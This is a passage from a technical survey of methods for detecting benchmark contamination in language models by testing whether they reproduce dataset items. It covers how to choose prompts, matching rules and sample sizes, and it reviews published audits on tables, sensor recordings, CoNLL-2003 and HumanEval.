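| Context | $k$ tokens | $k$ items |
| Where the context precedes the target | In the model's training data | In the evaluation dataset |
| Decoding | Greedy | Not specified |
| Matching rule | Exact match | Not specified |
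| Result for a whole dataset | Share of sampled strings | Share of all items |

The most important difference is in the third row. In the original definition, the tester knows that the prompt and the string occur together in the training data, and the experiment shows whether the model can reproduce the string when given the prompt. Sainz and colleagues require only that the context and the item occur together in the benchmark. The tester wants to find out whether the benchmark was in the training data.

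Used this way, extractability becomes a test of whether an item was in the training data, and the test can give false positives. A model may correctly guess an easy benchmark item it was never trained on, leading the tester to infer that the item was in the training data. This error can't occur when the definition is applied to text already known to be in the training data. If GPT-Neo correctly continues a list of consecutive numbers from the Pile, it may be generous to call the list memorised, but the list was certainly in the Pile.

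*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that extractability tests assume the model would have failed to generate the string without training on it. The paper calls this assumption reasonable for long and complex strings, but not necessarily for shorter or simpler ones.

There is a good argument that the assumption holds for data tables. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) point out that tables contain random variables, such as measurements, and that a model cannot consistently reproduce random values it has not encountered. The names and numbers in an arithmetic problem are similarly arbitrary, but a model could guess much more of a list of true-or-false statements about well-known facts.

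The adapted definition also no longer guarantees that the prompt matches the training data. Carlini and colleagues took each prefix from the training data, so it exactly matched the text that preceded the string there. A prompt taken from a benchmark file may not match, because any copy in the training data may have had its items in a different order or format. The model can then fail to reproduce an item that it has memorised.

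*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* divides any extraction procedure into five parts: the model, the decoding method, the rule for choosing prompts, the scoring method, and the rule for when a score supports a claim of memorisation. Sainz and colleagues specify the model and most of the prompt, but not how to decode or how closely an output must match. They count every generated item towards contamination without comparing the result with text the model cannot have seen.

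### Choosing a file and an order

Suppose a tester applies the preceding-items test to a benchmark of 1,000 arithmetic problems, each a question with its answer. The tester first chooses a file. Many benchmarks are split into training, development and test portions, and each portion needs its own ratio because a leaked test portion does more damage than a leaked training portion. A single ratio for all the portions would not show which one had leaked.

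The same benchmark may also be available in several places, with the items in a different order in some copies. A random shuffle removes nearly all of the sequence that the test depends on. In a file of $N$ items, each neighbouring pair has a $1/N$ chance of remaining adjacent in the same order after a shuffle. A file of 1,000 items has 999 such pairs, so on average about one survives.

If the training data contained a shuffled copy, the model might have memorised every problem and still fail nearly every time, because the preceding problems in the tester's file would not indicate which problem comes next. Greedy decoding produces only one continuation for each prompt, and that continuation might be a different problem from the same benchmark. A tester can detect this by comparing each output with the whole dataset as well as with the expected item. An output that reproduces another item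 word for word is good evidence of contamination, although it does not count towards the ratio as Sainz and colleagues define it.

Where the tester looks in the file matters too. Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on well-known tables in the format in which they are usually distributed, plain text with one row per line and commas between values. In their header test, the model receives the opening rows and has to continue from there. In their row completion test, it receives several consecutive rows from a random position and has to produce the next one verbatim. This is the closest working version of the preceding-items test, with a row as the item.

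Both models could continue the opening rows of Adult, a table of census records, and of Housing, a table of house prices. Bordt and colleagues found no evidence that the models had memorised rows from random positions in the same two files. They note that the opening rows of popular tables often appear in notebooks, which show code alongside its output. A tester who tried only the first 20 rows of Adult could therefore report a high ratio for a file that the model mostly cannot reproduce. Test items should come from the whole file, chosen at random if the tester cannot try them all.

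Sorting makes some items easier to predict without memorisation. The Iris table, which records the measurements of flowers from three species, lists all the flowers of one species before those of the next. The species at the end of each row is therefore nearly always the same as in the row above. A model can copy it, so only the measurements test memorisation.

### Turning items into text

A language model takes a single run of text as input, so the tester must choose a format for each item. A problem could appear with its field names in quotation marks and braces, as one line of a table, or after the words "Question:" and "Answer:". Ideally the tester would use the format of the copy in the training data, but the tester rarely knows what that is. The format of the original release file is a sensible first choice, since people are likely to have copied the file unchanged.

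A tester can try two or three formats and count an item if it passes in any of them. This will give a higher ratio than any single format does, so every model in a comparison has to be tested with the same formats.

The fixed words of a template provide no evidence of memorisation, because the preceding items show the model where they go. They do little harm under an exact-match rule, since the model must also produce everything else, but they inflate the score if the tester gives credit for partial matches. Long random identifiers can hide memorisation, because a model that recites the rest of a problem perfectly will still fail if it gets one character of a 32-character code wrong. But a correct code is very strong evidence, so a tester might leave identifiers out of the main comparison and record separately whether the model produced them.

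Including the answer in the item can only lower the ratio, because the model has more to get right. If people assigned the labels and the text does not determine them, reproducing the labels for many items suggests that they were in the training data. For an arithmetic problem, the answer adds little evidence, because a model that has written out the question can usually work out the answer. Comparing the question and the answer separately lets the tester distinguish a leak of the benchmark's source text from a leak of its labels. But the answer should never be the only part compared, because a model that guesses on a four-option test will choose the right letter a quarter of the time.

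An exact-match rule is much harder to satisfy on long items. If a model had a 99% chance of producing each token correctly, independently of the others, it would reproduce 82% of 20-token items and 13% of 200-token items. Biderman and colleagues found perfect reproduction more often than a constant chance of error would produce, but the direction of the effect is still clear. A dataset of long passages can therefore get a lower ratio than a dataset of short questions even if the model has retained the same proportion of the text in each. Reproducing a long item is also stronger evidence of memorisation, because short items are easier to guess.

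To make datasets with different item lengths comparable, a tester could require the model to reproduce the same number of tokens from each item, as Carlini and colleagues did with their 50-token suffixes. The tester would then check only the opening of a long item. The result would be less sensitive to length, but it would no longer measure the share of items that the model reproduces in full.

If an item is identical to one of the $k$ items before it, the model can pass by copying from the prompt. Near-copies, such as two problems that differ in a single number, are almost as bad. In SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, several consecutive questions are about the same passage. If each item includes the passage, most of the next item is already in the prompt, and only the question and answer test the model's memory. The tester should remove repeated items before starting and write each shared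 passage only once.

### Choosing the context and the prompt

The amount of text in $k$ preceding items varies widely between datasets. With $k = 5$, the prompt is 50 tokens long if each item has 10 tokens, and 450 if each has 90. The extraction rate that Carlini and colleagues measured for the largest GPT-Neo model nearly doubled between these two prompt lengths, so using $k = 5$ for every dataset gives the model more help on some than on others. Reporting the average prompt length in tokens alongside $k$ would show this difference.

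Additional context identifies the place in the file, which helps only a model that has memorised the file. It also shows the format, vocabulary and range of typical values, which makes guessing easier for any model.

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, found that adding examples from the same dataset to the prompt typically raised a model's confidence on datasets that were not in its training data, but could lower it on datasets that were. They attribute the drop to the examples disrupting memorised patterns, and they use the difference to detect contamination. The result matters for the choice of $k$ because it suggests that a longer prompt does not always favour memorised text. The preceding-items test may cause less disruption because its examples appear in the order of the original file. If the training data contained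 the items separately or in another order, though, the extra context could still interfere with recall.

It is therefore safer to choose a few values of $k$, such as 1, 5 and 20, before starting and to report the ratio for each. The largest usable value depends on how much text the model accepts in a prompt. If the ratio rises with $k$, the cause could be better recall or better guessing, and the curve alone is not enough to tell which.

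A model that has only been pre-trained will continue the text, so the prompt needs only the preceding items. Without instructions, a chat model may instead comment on the items or solve the last problem again. Bordt and colleagues dealt with this by including worked examples of the task, each showing a block of rows followed by the correct next row.

*Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets! Implications on Human Activity Recognition Research* (2024) used the same method to test GPT-4 on recordings from wearable sensors. Each prompt began with an instruction to act as an autocomplete tool for wearable sensor datasets, and seven examples, each containing ten rows and the correct eleventh. It ended with ten consecutive rows from a random point in the file and a request for the next row verbatim.

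The context in that study was nominally ten rows, but each prompt contained 87 rows of the dataset: seven examples of eleven rows each and the ten rows before the target. The examples help the model understand the task, but they also give it more material to copy. Because they come from the same file as the test rows, a tester has to make sure that none of them contains the target row. With sensor data, the model can produce the target just by copying the preceding row if the reading has not changed. Examples from a different dataset in the same format would show the model what to do without revealing anything about the file under test.

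Adding instructions to the prompt also moves the test further from both definitions, which allow only the text that came before the target. If the prompt names the benchmark, for example, the name might lead a model to produce a target that it would not have produced from the items alone. The description of the procedure should therefore include any such addition.

### Decoding and comparing

Greedy decoding is the natural default because it gives each item one attempt and a fixed result. Beam search extracted only slightly more in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. The two methods gave the same output only 45% of the time, so most of the differences were probably between outputs that both failed the test. Random sampling matters more if the tester makes repeated attempts, because counting an item as extracted after any success in ten gives a much higher ratio than making a single attempt.

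Choosing the best of several prompts has a similar effect. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also called *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), used a header test that cut the file at random positions in rows 2, 4, 6 and 8, prompted the model to continue from each cut, and kept the best completion. Keeping the best made little difference there, because the model either completed many rows or failed to complete even one. On items that a model has only partly memorised, the best of four attempts could look much better than a typical one.

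The tester also has to decide where to cut the output, because the model may finish the item and go straight on to the next. Cutting at the first blank line works if every item ends with one. Cutting to the length of the true item is simpler but can produce false matches. For example, if the true answer is 16 and the model writes 160, the output is cut to 16 and counted as a match.

Before comparing the texts, the tester may normalise them by removing differences that do not matter. Treating two spaces as one, or curly quotation marks as straight ones, carries little risk and recovers items that fail only on such details. Stronger normalisation can remove evidence of memorisation. For example, rounding 5.137 to 5.1 in a table of measurements discards the digits that are hardest to guess. The tester should set the rules before seeing any outputs, because someone who changes them afterwards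 can raise or lower the ratio at will.

Take one item from the invented benchmark:

> Question: How many eggs does Mina have left after she sells 14 of her 30 eggs? Answer: 16

If the model generates exactly this from the five problems before it, the item passes. If it writes "eats" where the original has "sells", the item fails, although the other 17 words and numbers are correct. A person who read the output would hardly doubt that the model had encountered this problem, since it produced the name, both quantities and the answer. The item still fails under the exact-match rule, because no reasonable normalisation would turn "eats" into "sells".

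A tester could accept an output if at least 90% of the words are correct in their positions. The Mina item would then pass with 94%. The tester could instead allow a small number of edits, which works better when the output has an added or missing word. Either rule will raise the ratio by including both real near-misses and good guesses. Averaging the scores of all the items is worse, because a model gets some credit every time it reproduces the template. In the Mina problem, the words "Question" and "Answer" alone are worth 11%. Reporting the exact-match ratio beside the looser one makes the result easier to compare with other work.

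### Counting the items

With $k = 5$, the first five of the 1,000 problems do not have five problems before them. That leaves 995 eligible items. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model reproduces 199 of them exactly. The ratio is

$$\frac{199}{995} = 20.0\% \text{ of the eligible items, or } \frac{199}{1000} = 19.9\% \text{ of all items.}$$

Sainz and colleagues divide by the total number of items, which gives 19.9%. Dividing by the eligible items is fairer, since the model was not tested on the other five. The tester could also give the early items a shorter context, but then the items would not all get the same test, and the first would still have no context.

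The difference is trivial here, but it grows when the file is short or $k$ is large. In the row completion test on Iris in the earlier *Elephants Never Forget* paper, GPT-3.5 completed 35 of 136 rows (25.7%) and GPT-4 completed 125 (91.9%). Dividing by all 150 flowers in Iris would reduce GPT-4's share to 83.3%. Giving the counts, as the paper does, lets readers calculate the share either way.

Duplicates can have a larger effect than the choice of denominator. If 100 of the 199 reproduced problems were exact copies of one of the five problems before them, excluding those 100 would leave 99 reproduced problems out of 895 and lower the ratio from 20.0% to 11.1%.

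Testing every item may cost too much, especially with a large benchmark and long prompts. If the tester draws 200 of the eligible problems at random and the model reproduces 40, the estimate is again 20%, but it is now uncertain. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty in a proportion. For a proportion $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1 - \hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

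where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With $\hat p = 0.2$ and $n = 200$, the interval runs from about 15% to 26%. It is slightly too wide in this case, because the sample is a fifth of the whole file and the formula assumes a much larger one.

Small samples give much wider intervals. The study of sensor datasets repeated its test 25 times. If a model succeeded in 5 of 25 tests, the interval would run from about 9% to 39%. If it never succeeded, the true rate could still be as high as 13%. Twenty-five tests can show that a model reproduces some rows, but they are too few to measure what share of the file it would reproduce.

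The interval accounts only for random variation in which problems were sampled. Another format, another value of $k$ or a looser matching rule might have given 10% or 35%, and the interval does not account for this. It also does not apply if the tester took the first 200 problems in the file instead of a random sample, because the model may do unusually well on those.

### What the ratio measures

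A ratio of 20% means that the model reproduced a fifth of the items under one particular procedure, not that a fifth of the items were in the training data. For models with open training data, Sainz and colleagues propose a different measure, benchmark data overlap, which is the percentage of the benchmark that a search finds in the corpus. This percentage can differ greatly from the ratio of reproduced items.

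Two models can have the same ratio of 20% with different amounts of contamination. Suppose one model's training data contained all 1,000 problems and it memorised a fifth of them, while the other's contained only 200 and it memorised them all. The overlap is 100% for the first model and 20% for the second, but the preceding-items test cannot distinguish them. If the corpus is open, a tester could compute both the overlap and the ratio to see how much of the contamination the extraction test misses, but only the ratio is available if the corpus is closed.

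The ratio can also be higher than the overlap if the model guesses some items that were never in its training data. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) warns that when testers ask a model to complete test prompts, a correct completion does not necessarily indicate contamination, and a model trained on altered versions of the test items will not complete the originals. The ratio is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of items in the training data. To treat it as a lower limit, a tester would have to show that guessing explains few of the successes, for instance by running the same procedure on similar items written after the training cutoff.

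*Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) calls a dataset fully contaminated if every item was in the training data, partially contaminated if at least one was, and clean if none was. Extracting one long item that the model could not have guessed is enough to establish partial contamination, even if it is the only success in 1,000 (a ratio of 0.1%). A ratio of zero does not show that the dataset is clean, because, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* explains, models do not memorise all of their training data and no single procedure extracts everything they have memorised.

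To compare two models, both must be tested with the same file, format, context, decoding method and matching rule. Even then, a higher ratio may not mean more contamination. Carlini and colleagues found that larger models reproduce more of the same training data, so a small and a large model trained on identical copies of a benchmark could have very different ratios.

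## Audits that prompt with preceding items or the dataset's name

Some audits prompt a model with a request that names the dataset, and others with several consecutive rows from it. Both kinds of prompt come close to the adapted definition. Researchers tried them in 2023 and 2024, mainly on ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now obsolete, but the results show how the method behaves on real files.

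### The opening lines of CoNLL-2003

CoNLL-2003 gives one word of news text per line, followed by labels that show whether the word belongs to the name of a person, organisation or place. Its training split opens with the sentence "EU rejects German call to boycott British lamb". When Sainz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the first instances of that split, it produced this sentence and the lines after it, with their labels. WizardCoder, an open model for programming, wrote the same lines below a code comment that described the file. GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, reproduced the text up to the words "The European Commission", but it kept only the name labels and omitted the original's two columns of grammatical labels, so its output would fail an exact comparison with the official file. All three models had been trained on code from GitHub, where people had uploaded the dataset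 several times.

The words are better evidence of memorisation than the labels here, because any competent model would label "EU" as an organisation. *Did ChatGPT cheat on your test?* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023), an earlier blog post by the same group, reports that ChatGPT could also generate the development and test splits, and that it repeated the annotators' mistakes, such as labelling China as a person. A model that worked out the labels would be unlikely to make the same mistakes. By then, at least three papers had used CoNLL-2003 to score ChatGPT or Codex, another OpenAI model, as if the dataset were new to them.

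The opening of a dataset file can circulate without the rest. A search of ROOTS, the public corpus used to train the language model BLOOM, found only the first sentence of CoNLL-2003 with its labels. A model trained on that corpus might recite the sentence perfectly without having been trained on the test split. Asking a model for the "first instances" of a split therefore gives little evidence about whether later items were in its training data.

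### Naming a dataset and continuing it

A prompt that only names a dataset gives the model none of the dataset's text to copy, so verbatim output is strong evidence of memorisation. But the model has to connect the name with the contents, and it may fail to do so if its training data included the items in a file that never mentioned the name.

A prompt made of preceding rows doesn't need the dataset's name, and a tester can take the rows from anywhere in the file and so check all of it. But preceding rows also make it easier for a model to guess the next row without having memorised it, and they help it recall that row only if the training copy had the rows in the same order.

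In the earlier of their two papers, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a table's name and column headings, with sample rows from other tables as a guide, and asked for a random row. For Diabetes, a table of medical measurements, 52.7% of GPT-3.5's rows and 53.3% of GPT-4's were copies of real ones. Given consecutive rows of the same table, GPT-3.5 produced the correct next row in only 18 of 250 attempts (7.2%).

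These percentages are not directly comparable, because a model can reach a high share of copies by repeating the same few rows. GPT-4 did this on other tables. About 11% of the rows it generated for Adult (census records) and 10% of those for Housing (house prices) were copies, and most of these repeated the first ten rows of the file. A tester who prompts with a dataset's name should therefore count how many different items the model reproduces.

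OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified is a newer example of the same approach. Gemini 3 Flash needed little more than an item's identifier to reproduce material from that item.

### Grades and databases

Sainz and colleagues adapted their prompt to other datasets by changing the name, split and format, then graded the results. They called a dataset contaminated if ChatGPT generated real examples with text and labels, suspicious if it generated only characteristic details such as the file format or identifiers, and clean if nothing in the output reflected the original. ChatGPT generated accurate examples from SQuAD 2.0 and from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For ACE05, it produced a valid format and plausible document identifiers, but the example itself was invented.

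A model can learn such details from guidelines, papers or code that describe a dataset's format without including its items, so the blog post is wrong to treat them as proof that the model saw the dataset in training. FICO, a table of credit records, is available only to people who sign an agreement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could both list its column headings, but Bordt and colleagues found no evidence that either had memorised its rows. Whether a model gives such details also depends on the prompt. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 answered that it did not know FICO's headings, but it listed them when Bordt and colleagues first gave it examples from other tables.

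The *LM Contamination Index* is a database of such findings, compiled by hand at HiTZ, the Basque research centre where several of these researchers work. It uses the same three grades but accepts more kinds of evidence. A dataset counts as contaminated if someone has found it in the training data or if a model trained on that data can generate examples from it. In the first case, the index also gives a percentage. "Clean" means that nobody has found any sign of contamination, and a blank means that nobody has run an experiment. The grades are useful as a warning, but a dataset from which a model reproduced one example gets the same grade as a dataset that was entirely in the training data.

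A larger collection followed in 2024, when a workshop on contamination invited researchers to submit evidence to a public database. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) counts 566 entries from 23 contributors, covering 91 datasets and 42 corpora or models. Each entry gives a percentage for the training, development and test splits and states whether the evidence comes from a search of the data or from the model's behaviour. Any percentage above 0 counts as contamination. The report lists 432 positive and 144 negative findings, which add up to 576 rather than 566, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

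The database does not provide contamination ratios that can be compared across models. In it, GPT-3 has the most contaminated test sets, 24, but OpenAI had searched GPT-3's training data and published the results. A model whose developer published nothing could easily have fewer entries and more contamination. Sainz and colleagues call the evidence hardly comparable and advise users to check how each finding was obtained.

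### Asking for examples of a task

In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) looked for signs that models had been trained on any examples of a task, not just leaked test items, since such training undermines a zero-shot claim. They instructed models to generate examples of a task and accepted the output as evidence even if it matched nothing in the dataset. The study covered 12 models and 17 tasks. In the GPT-3 series, later versions generated more training examples than earlier ones, and their zero-shot scores rose at about the same rate.

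Both trends could have another cause. A more capable model can make up a plausible example from a description of the task, and it also tends to perform better on the task. Generated examples are weak evidence of contamination unless they match real items.

For Spider, a dataset in which models translate questions into database queries, Li and Flanigan gave each model a question and checked whether its query was identical to the one in the dataset. The number of matches correlated with accuracy across models (R = 0.88), which they took as strong evidence that contamination had raised the scores. But a query that matches the dataset's is also a correct answer, and many simple questions have one obvious query, so some correlation would appear even if no model had trained on Spider.

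### Four tests on tables

The most detailed results come from Bordt and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tables. Six had been freely available online since before 2021. The other five, used as controls, were FICO, Spaceship Titanic (released in 2022), and three tables that the researchers had compiled themselves. One of those three, ACS Income, is a good matched control for Adult because it closely resembles Adult but came from a 2022 census survey.

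A model passes the header test if it completes at least the next row of the file. The worked examples in the prompt come from other tables, so they contain no information about the table being tested. Both models passed on all six public tables and failed on all five controls. GPT-4 continued the Adult table for seven rows without an error.

In the earlier paper, the example prompt for row completion contains 15 rows before the target. Feature completion is a partial-prompt test in which the model is given a row with one value missing and has to supply it. The researchers chose values that are nearly unique, such as passengers' names in Titanic, a table of the ship's passengers, or a three-decimal score for family history of diabetes. They omitted Iris because it has no column of nearly unique values.

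| Table | Next row, GPT-3.5 | Next row, GPT-4 | Missing value, GPT-3.5 | Missing value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 35/136 | 125/136 | – | – |
| Wine | 16/164 | 84/164 | 77/178 | 131/178 |
| Titanic | 194/250 | 222/250 | 238/250 | 236/250 |
| Diabetes | 18/250 | 79/250 | 237/250 | 243/250 |
| Adult | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 |
| Housing | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 | 1/250 |
| FICO | 1/250 | 2/250 | 2/250 | 14/250 |
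| Spaceship Titanic | 0/250 | 0/250 | 0/250 | 2/250 |
| ICU | 0/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 | 0/25 |
| ACS Income | 0/25 | 0/25 | 2/25 | 2/25 |
| ACS Travel | 0/25 | 0/25 | 2/25 | 0/25 |

Among the public tables, GPT-4 reproduced between 32% and 92% of the next rows in Iris, Wine, Titanic and Diabetes, but none in Adult or Housing. It could also generate all of Iris from the first few rows. Size may explain part of the difference, since Iris has 150 rows and Wine 178, while Housing has 20,640 and the training portion of Adult has 32,561.

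On the Diabetes dataset, the preceding-items test greatly underestimated how much of the table GPT-3.5 had memorised. The model gave the correct next row in 7% of cases, but when given the rest of a row it supplied the family-history score in 95%. It had evidently memorised at least part of most rows, but not their order. The difference between the two results is only partly due to a full row having nine values to get right instead of one.

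Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models with between 7 and 405 billion parameters. All five showed evidence of having memorised random rows of Iris. On the other public tables, most could continue the opening of the table but not random rows. The one clear exception was Google's Gemma 2 27B, which also reproduced random rows of Titanic.

### Memorised rows and predictable rows

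Bordt and colleagues judged each result by hand, taking into account how varied the table is, because a count of correct rows does not distinguish recall from guessing. Diabetes contains several partly random measurements per person, so they regard even a few rows as strong evidence of memorisation if the model produces them consistently. Iris contains many near-duplicates, so a model could get some rows right by prediction. They marked GPT-4's 92% on Iris as evidence of memorisation and GPT-3.5's 26% as ambiguous.

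FICO shows why the judgement is necessary. In an illustrated run, GPT-4 completed 1 of 25 rows correctly, a ratio of 4%. But that row consisted entirely of the value −9, and the file contains many identical rows, so the success is not evidence of memorisation. About 5.6% of the rows in FICO are duplicates, and removing them before the test would have prevented this success.

The researchers also marked GPT-3.5's 18 correct rows on Diabetes as ambiguous, although by their own reasoning 18 rows of near-unique measurements look like good evidence of memorisation. Because they judged the output by hand, another person might have graded it differently.

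Their first-token test replaces some of this judgement with a baseline. The prompt is the same as for row completion, but only the first token of the next row counts. The researchers compare the language model's accuracy with the best of three simple predictors: one that always chooses the most common token, and two standard statistical models that use the preceding rows.

| Table | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best simple predictor |
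|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 65% | 96% | 50% |
| Diabetes | 17% | 38% | 25% |
| Adult | 24% | 27% | 26% |
| FICO | 48% | 31% | 47% |

The test is most informative for Adult, because its rows are known to be in random order. A model that has never seen the file cannot do better than always choosing the most common token, and neither model clearly beat that baseline. In Wine and Housing, the simple predictors are right 95% of the time, so even a model that had memorised the file could score only slightly higher. The test does not work on Titanic either, because each row begins with the next passenger number, which a model can predict without memorisation.

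Similarity scores need a baseline too. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for random rows of the Adult dataset, the average generated row matched its closest row in the file on 13.3 of 15 values. The average real row matches its closest neighbour on 12.7, so most of the similarity comes from how repetitive the table is. The model never reproduced a complete row, mainly because it kept getting the census weight assigned to each person wrong, and that number is nearly unique.

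For files whose rows have no meaningful order, the same paper suggests comparing each output with the true next row and with randomly chosen rows. If the output is consistently closer to the true next row, the model must have learned something about the file's order. The comparison with random rows controls for the general look of the table, which all its rows share.

### Sensor recordings

Guessing is a much greater problem when each row is a reading taken a few milliseconds after the last. *Large Language Models Memorize Sensor Datasets! Implications on Human Activity Recognition Research* (2024) ran the row completion test on GPT-4 with five sets of recordings from wearable devices, 25 times per file. Instead of counting exact matches, the study scored each output by

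$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{edits needed to turn the output into the true row}}{\text{length of the true row} + \text{length of the output}}$$

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The average scores ranged from 0.74 for the PAMAP2 dataset to 0.94 for Capture-24.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Two rows of equal length can differ in every character and still score 0.5 by this formula, because turning one into the other takes only one edit per character. Rows of numbers in the same format will also agree on many characters by chance.

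Capture-24 had the highest score but probably the least evidence of memorisation. The paper prints an extract in which readings are 10 milliseconds apart and 19 consecutive rows have identical sensor values. A program that copied the last row and added 10 milliseconds to the time would nearly always be right. In MHEALTH, another dataset, GPT-4 reproduced some rotation readings to several decimal places, but those values stay the same for several rows at a time. For PAMAP2 and HHAR, most of the correct output consisted of times, activity labels and device names.

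A changing signal is harder to guess when it is noisier and when the file records it more finely. Suppose readings vary unpredictably around a smooth curve, with a standard deviation of ten units in the last recorded digit. Even someone who knew the curve exactly would guess a reading correctly only about 4% of the time. For three independent sensors of this kind, the chance of getting all three right falls to about 1 in 16,000. In the study's example prompt, one accelerometer reading changes from 9.8441 to 9.7041 between consecutive rows, while three other values in the same rows do not change. Predicting the changed reading correctly would be good evidence of memorisation. The other three values could be predicted by copying the previous row, so getting them right would be no evidence of it.

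The strongest evidence of memorisation comes from Daphnet, a dataset of sensor recordings from people with Parkinson's disease. GPT-4 reproduced many of the sensor values exactly for some participants, and the researchers conclude that the dataset was probably in the training data. That is plausible, but they published no scores for a program that repeats the last row or continues its trend. Testing the model on new recordings from the same kind of device would be an even better check. Without either comparison, we cannot tell how many of the correct values came from memory.

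### Sample size and file order

Among these audits, only the Iris and Wine results approximate the contamination ratio of a whole dataset. Including their headers, Iris has 151 lines and Wine has 179. Subtracting the first 15 lines leaves 136 and 164, which match the numbers of rows in the results, so Bordt and colleagues appear to have tested every row with 15 lines before it. If so, GPT-4's ratios with $k = 15$ were 92% for Iris and 51% for Wine. Both tables are very small compared with modern benchmarks.

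The other results are estimates from samples. For Adult, no successes in 250 attempts means that the true rate is probably below 1.5%, a much tighter limit than 25 attempts can give. The single correct row in the illustrated FICO run gives a 95% interval from about 1% to 20%, which does not account for the possibility that the row was predictable without memorisation.

Tables suit the preceding-items test unusually well. Bordt and colleagues assume that each table has a canonical file, which people copy without changing the order or format of its rows. That assumption can fail. For example, a second diabetes table, included with the programming library scikit-learn, also exists in another version. Both GPT models could continue the opening of the scikit-learn version, but neither reproduced any of 250 random rows. If a model had memorised the other version, this test would not have detected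 it.

Question-and-answer benchmarks are often further from this ideal, since people quote individual questions, convert the files to new formats and shuffle the items. If the items were hard to guess, a high ratio on such a benchmark would be strong evidence that the model had trained on an ordered copy, but a low ratio could simply mean that the tester's file had a different order.

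## Audits that show the model part of an item

A tester can also show the model the beginning of an item and check whether it writes the rest. This partial-prompt test is now more common than prompting with preceding items. Let $x_i$ be the part of item $i$ that the tester shows and $y_i$ the rest. The item is extractable if $m(x_i) = y_i$, and the contamination ratio is again the share of extractable items.

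These audits do not depend on the order of the dataset. In any unaltered copy of an item, the first half comes directly before the second, whether the copy is in the original file, a shuffled one or a forum post about that one problem. If the training data contains such a copy, the target directly follows the prompt, as Carlini and colleagues' definition requires. The drawback is that the opening of an item reveals a lot about its ending, so a model may complete the item without having memorised it.

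### One problem tested both ways

HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, each with a description and a reference solution. Problem 67 asks for a function that works out how many mangoes are in a basket of fruit. Its description misspells "example" as "examble" and then gives four worked examples.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested whether models could reproduce this problem without being shown any of it. They used base models, which have not been post-trained to act as assistants. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and one test problem, and the model could keep writing after answering. Given problem 66, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved it and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 with their reference solutions, including the misspelling. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base also wrote out problem 67, and neither model could have done this by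 guessing.

In a partial-prompt test of the same problem, the tester might show the first 60% of the description. The prompt would then include the misspelling, so repeating it would not be evidence of memorisation. The model would still have to supply the worked examples, which use arbitrary numbers (5 apples, 6 oranges and 19 fruits in the first), although the sums follow from those numbers. Reproducing all the numbers would be good evidence of memorisation, but weaker than writing the whole problem without being shown any of it. Qin and colleagues make the same objection to partial prompts in general.

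The partial prompt works better than prompting with the previous problem if the training data contained problem 67 on its own, say in a blog post. A model might then complete the problem from its first half but not generate it after problem 66. Qin and colleagues reduce the dependence on order by accepting a match with any other item in the test set, so their method might detect a shuffled copy. It still requires the model to generate one test item when prompted with another.

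### Two early methods

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten items from each of 14 dataset splits, using two prompts for each item. The guided instruction named the dataset and the split, gave the opening of the item and its label, and asked for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. The general instruction asked for a completion without naming the dataset. One method classed a split as contaminated if the guided completions overlapped significantly more with the true text than the general completions did. A second method, which worked better, used GPT-4 to judge the guided completions and classed a split as contaminated if at least one of the ten was an exact match or at least two were near-exact matches.

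By that rule, GPT-4's training data included test or validation items from AG News, WNLI and XSum. GPT-4's verdicts agreed with those of two human experts in 27 of 28 cases, but the experts had read the same kind of output and applied the same rule. The agreement therefore shows that GPT-4 can recognise a match, but is little evidence of what was in the training data. Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence from a small experiment, in which they trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets that it had shown no sign of having memorised. It then reproduced at least one item from each.

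Some matches were easy to get. One WNLI prompt described a dog that chased a cat up a tree, ended with "It waited at the top", and included a label indicating that the missing sentence followed from the text. GPT-4 wrote "The cat waited at the top", which matched the missing sentence. A model could have produced this without memorising the item, by following WNLI's pattern of replacing a pronoun with a noun.

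Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, cut each item in five places instead of one. (This is a different Xu from the one behind *Infini-gram mini*.) They joined the question to its answer, and at each cut the model had to produce the next $n$ tokens by greedy decoding, with $n$ set to 5 or 10. For $S$ items and $K = 5$ cuts,

$$\text{n-gram accuracy} = \frac{1}{SK}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\left(\hat{X}_{i,j} = X_{i,j}\right)$$

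where $X_{i,j}$ is the true run of tokens after cut $j$ of item $i$ and $\hat{X}_{i,j}$ is the model's. An item with three correct runs out of five scores 0.6.

Five tokens are often easy to guess, so the researchers had ChatGPT paraphrase each benchmark three times and measured the same accuracy on the paraphrases. In their example, a model scores 38.47% on the original and 21.52% on the paraphrases, a relative drop of 44%. They then compared the drops on a benchmark's training and test sets. The comparison shows which set a model has memorised better, but it gives the same result for a model that has memorised both equally well as for one that has memorised neither.

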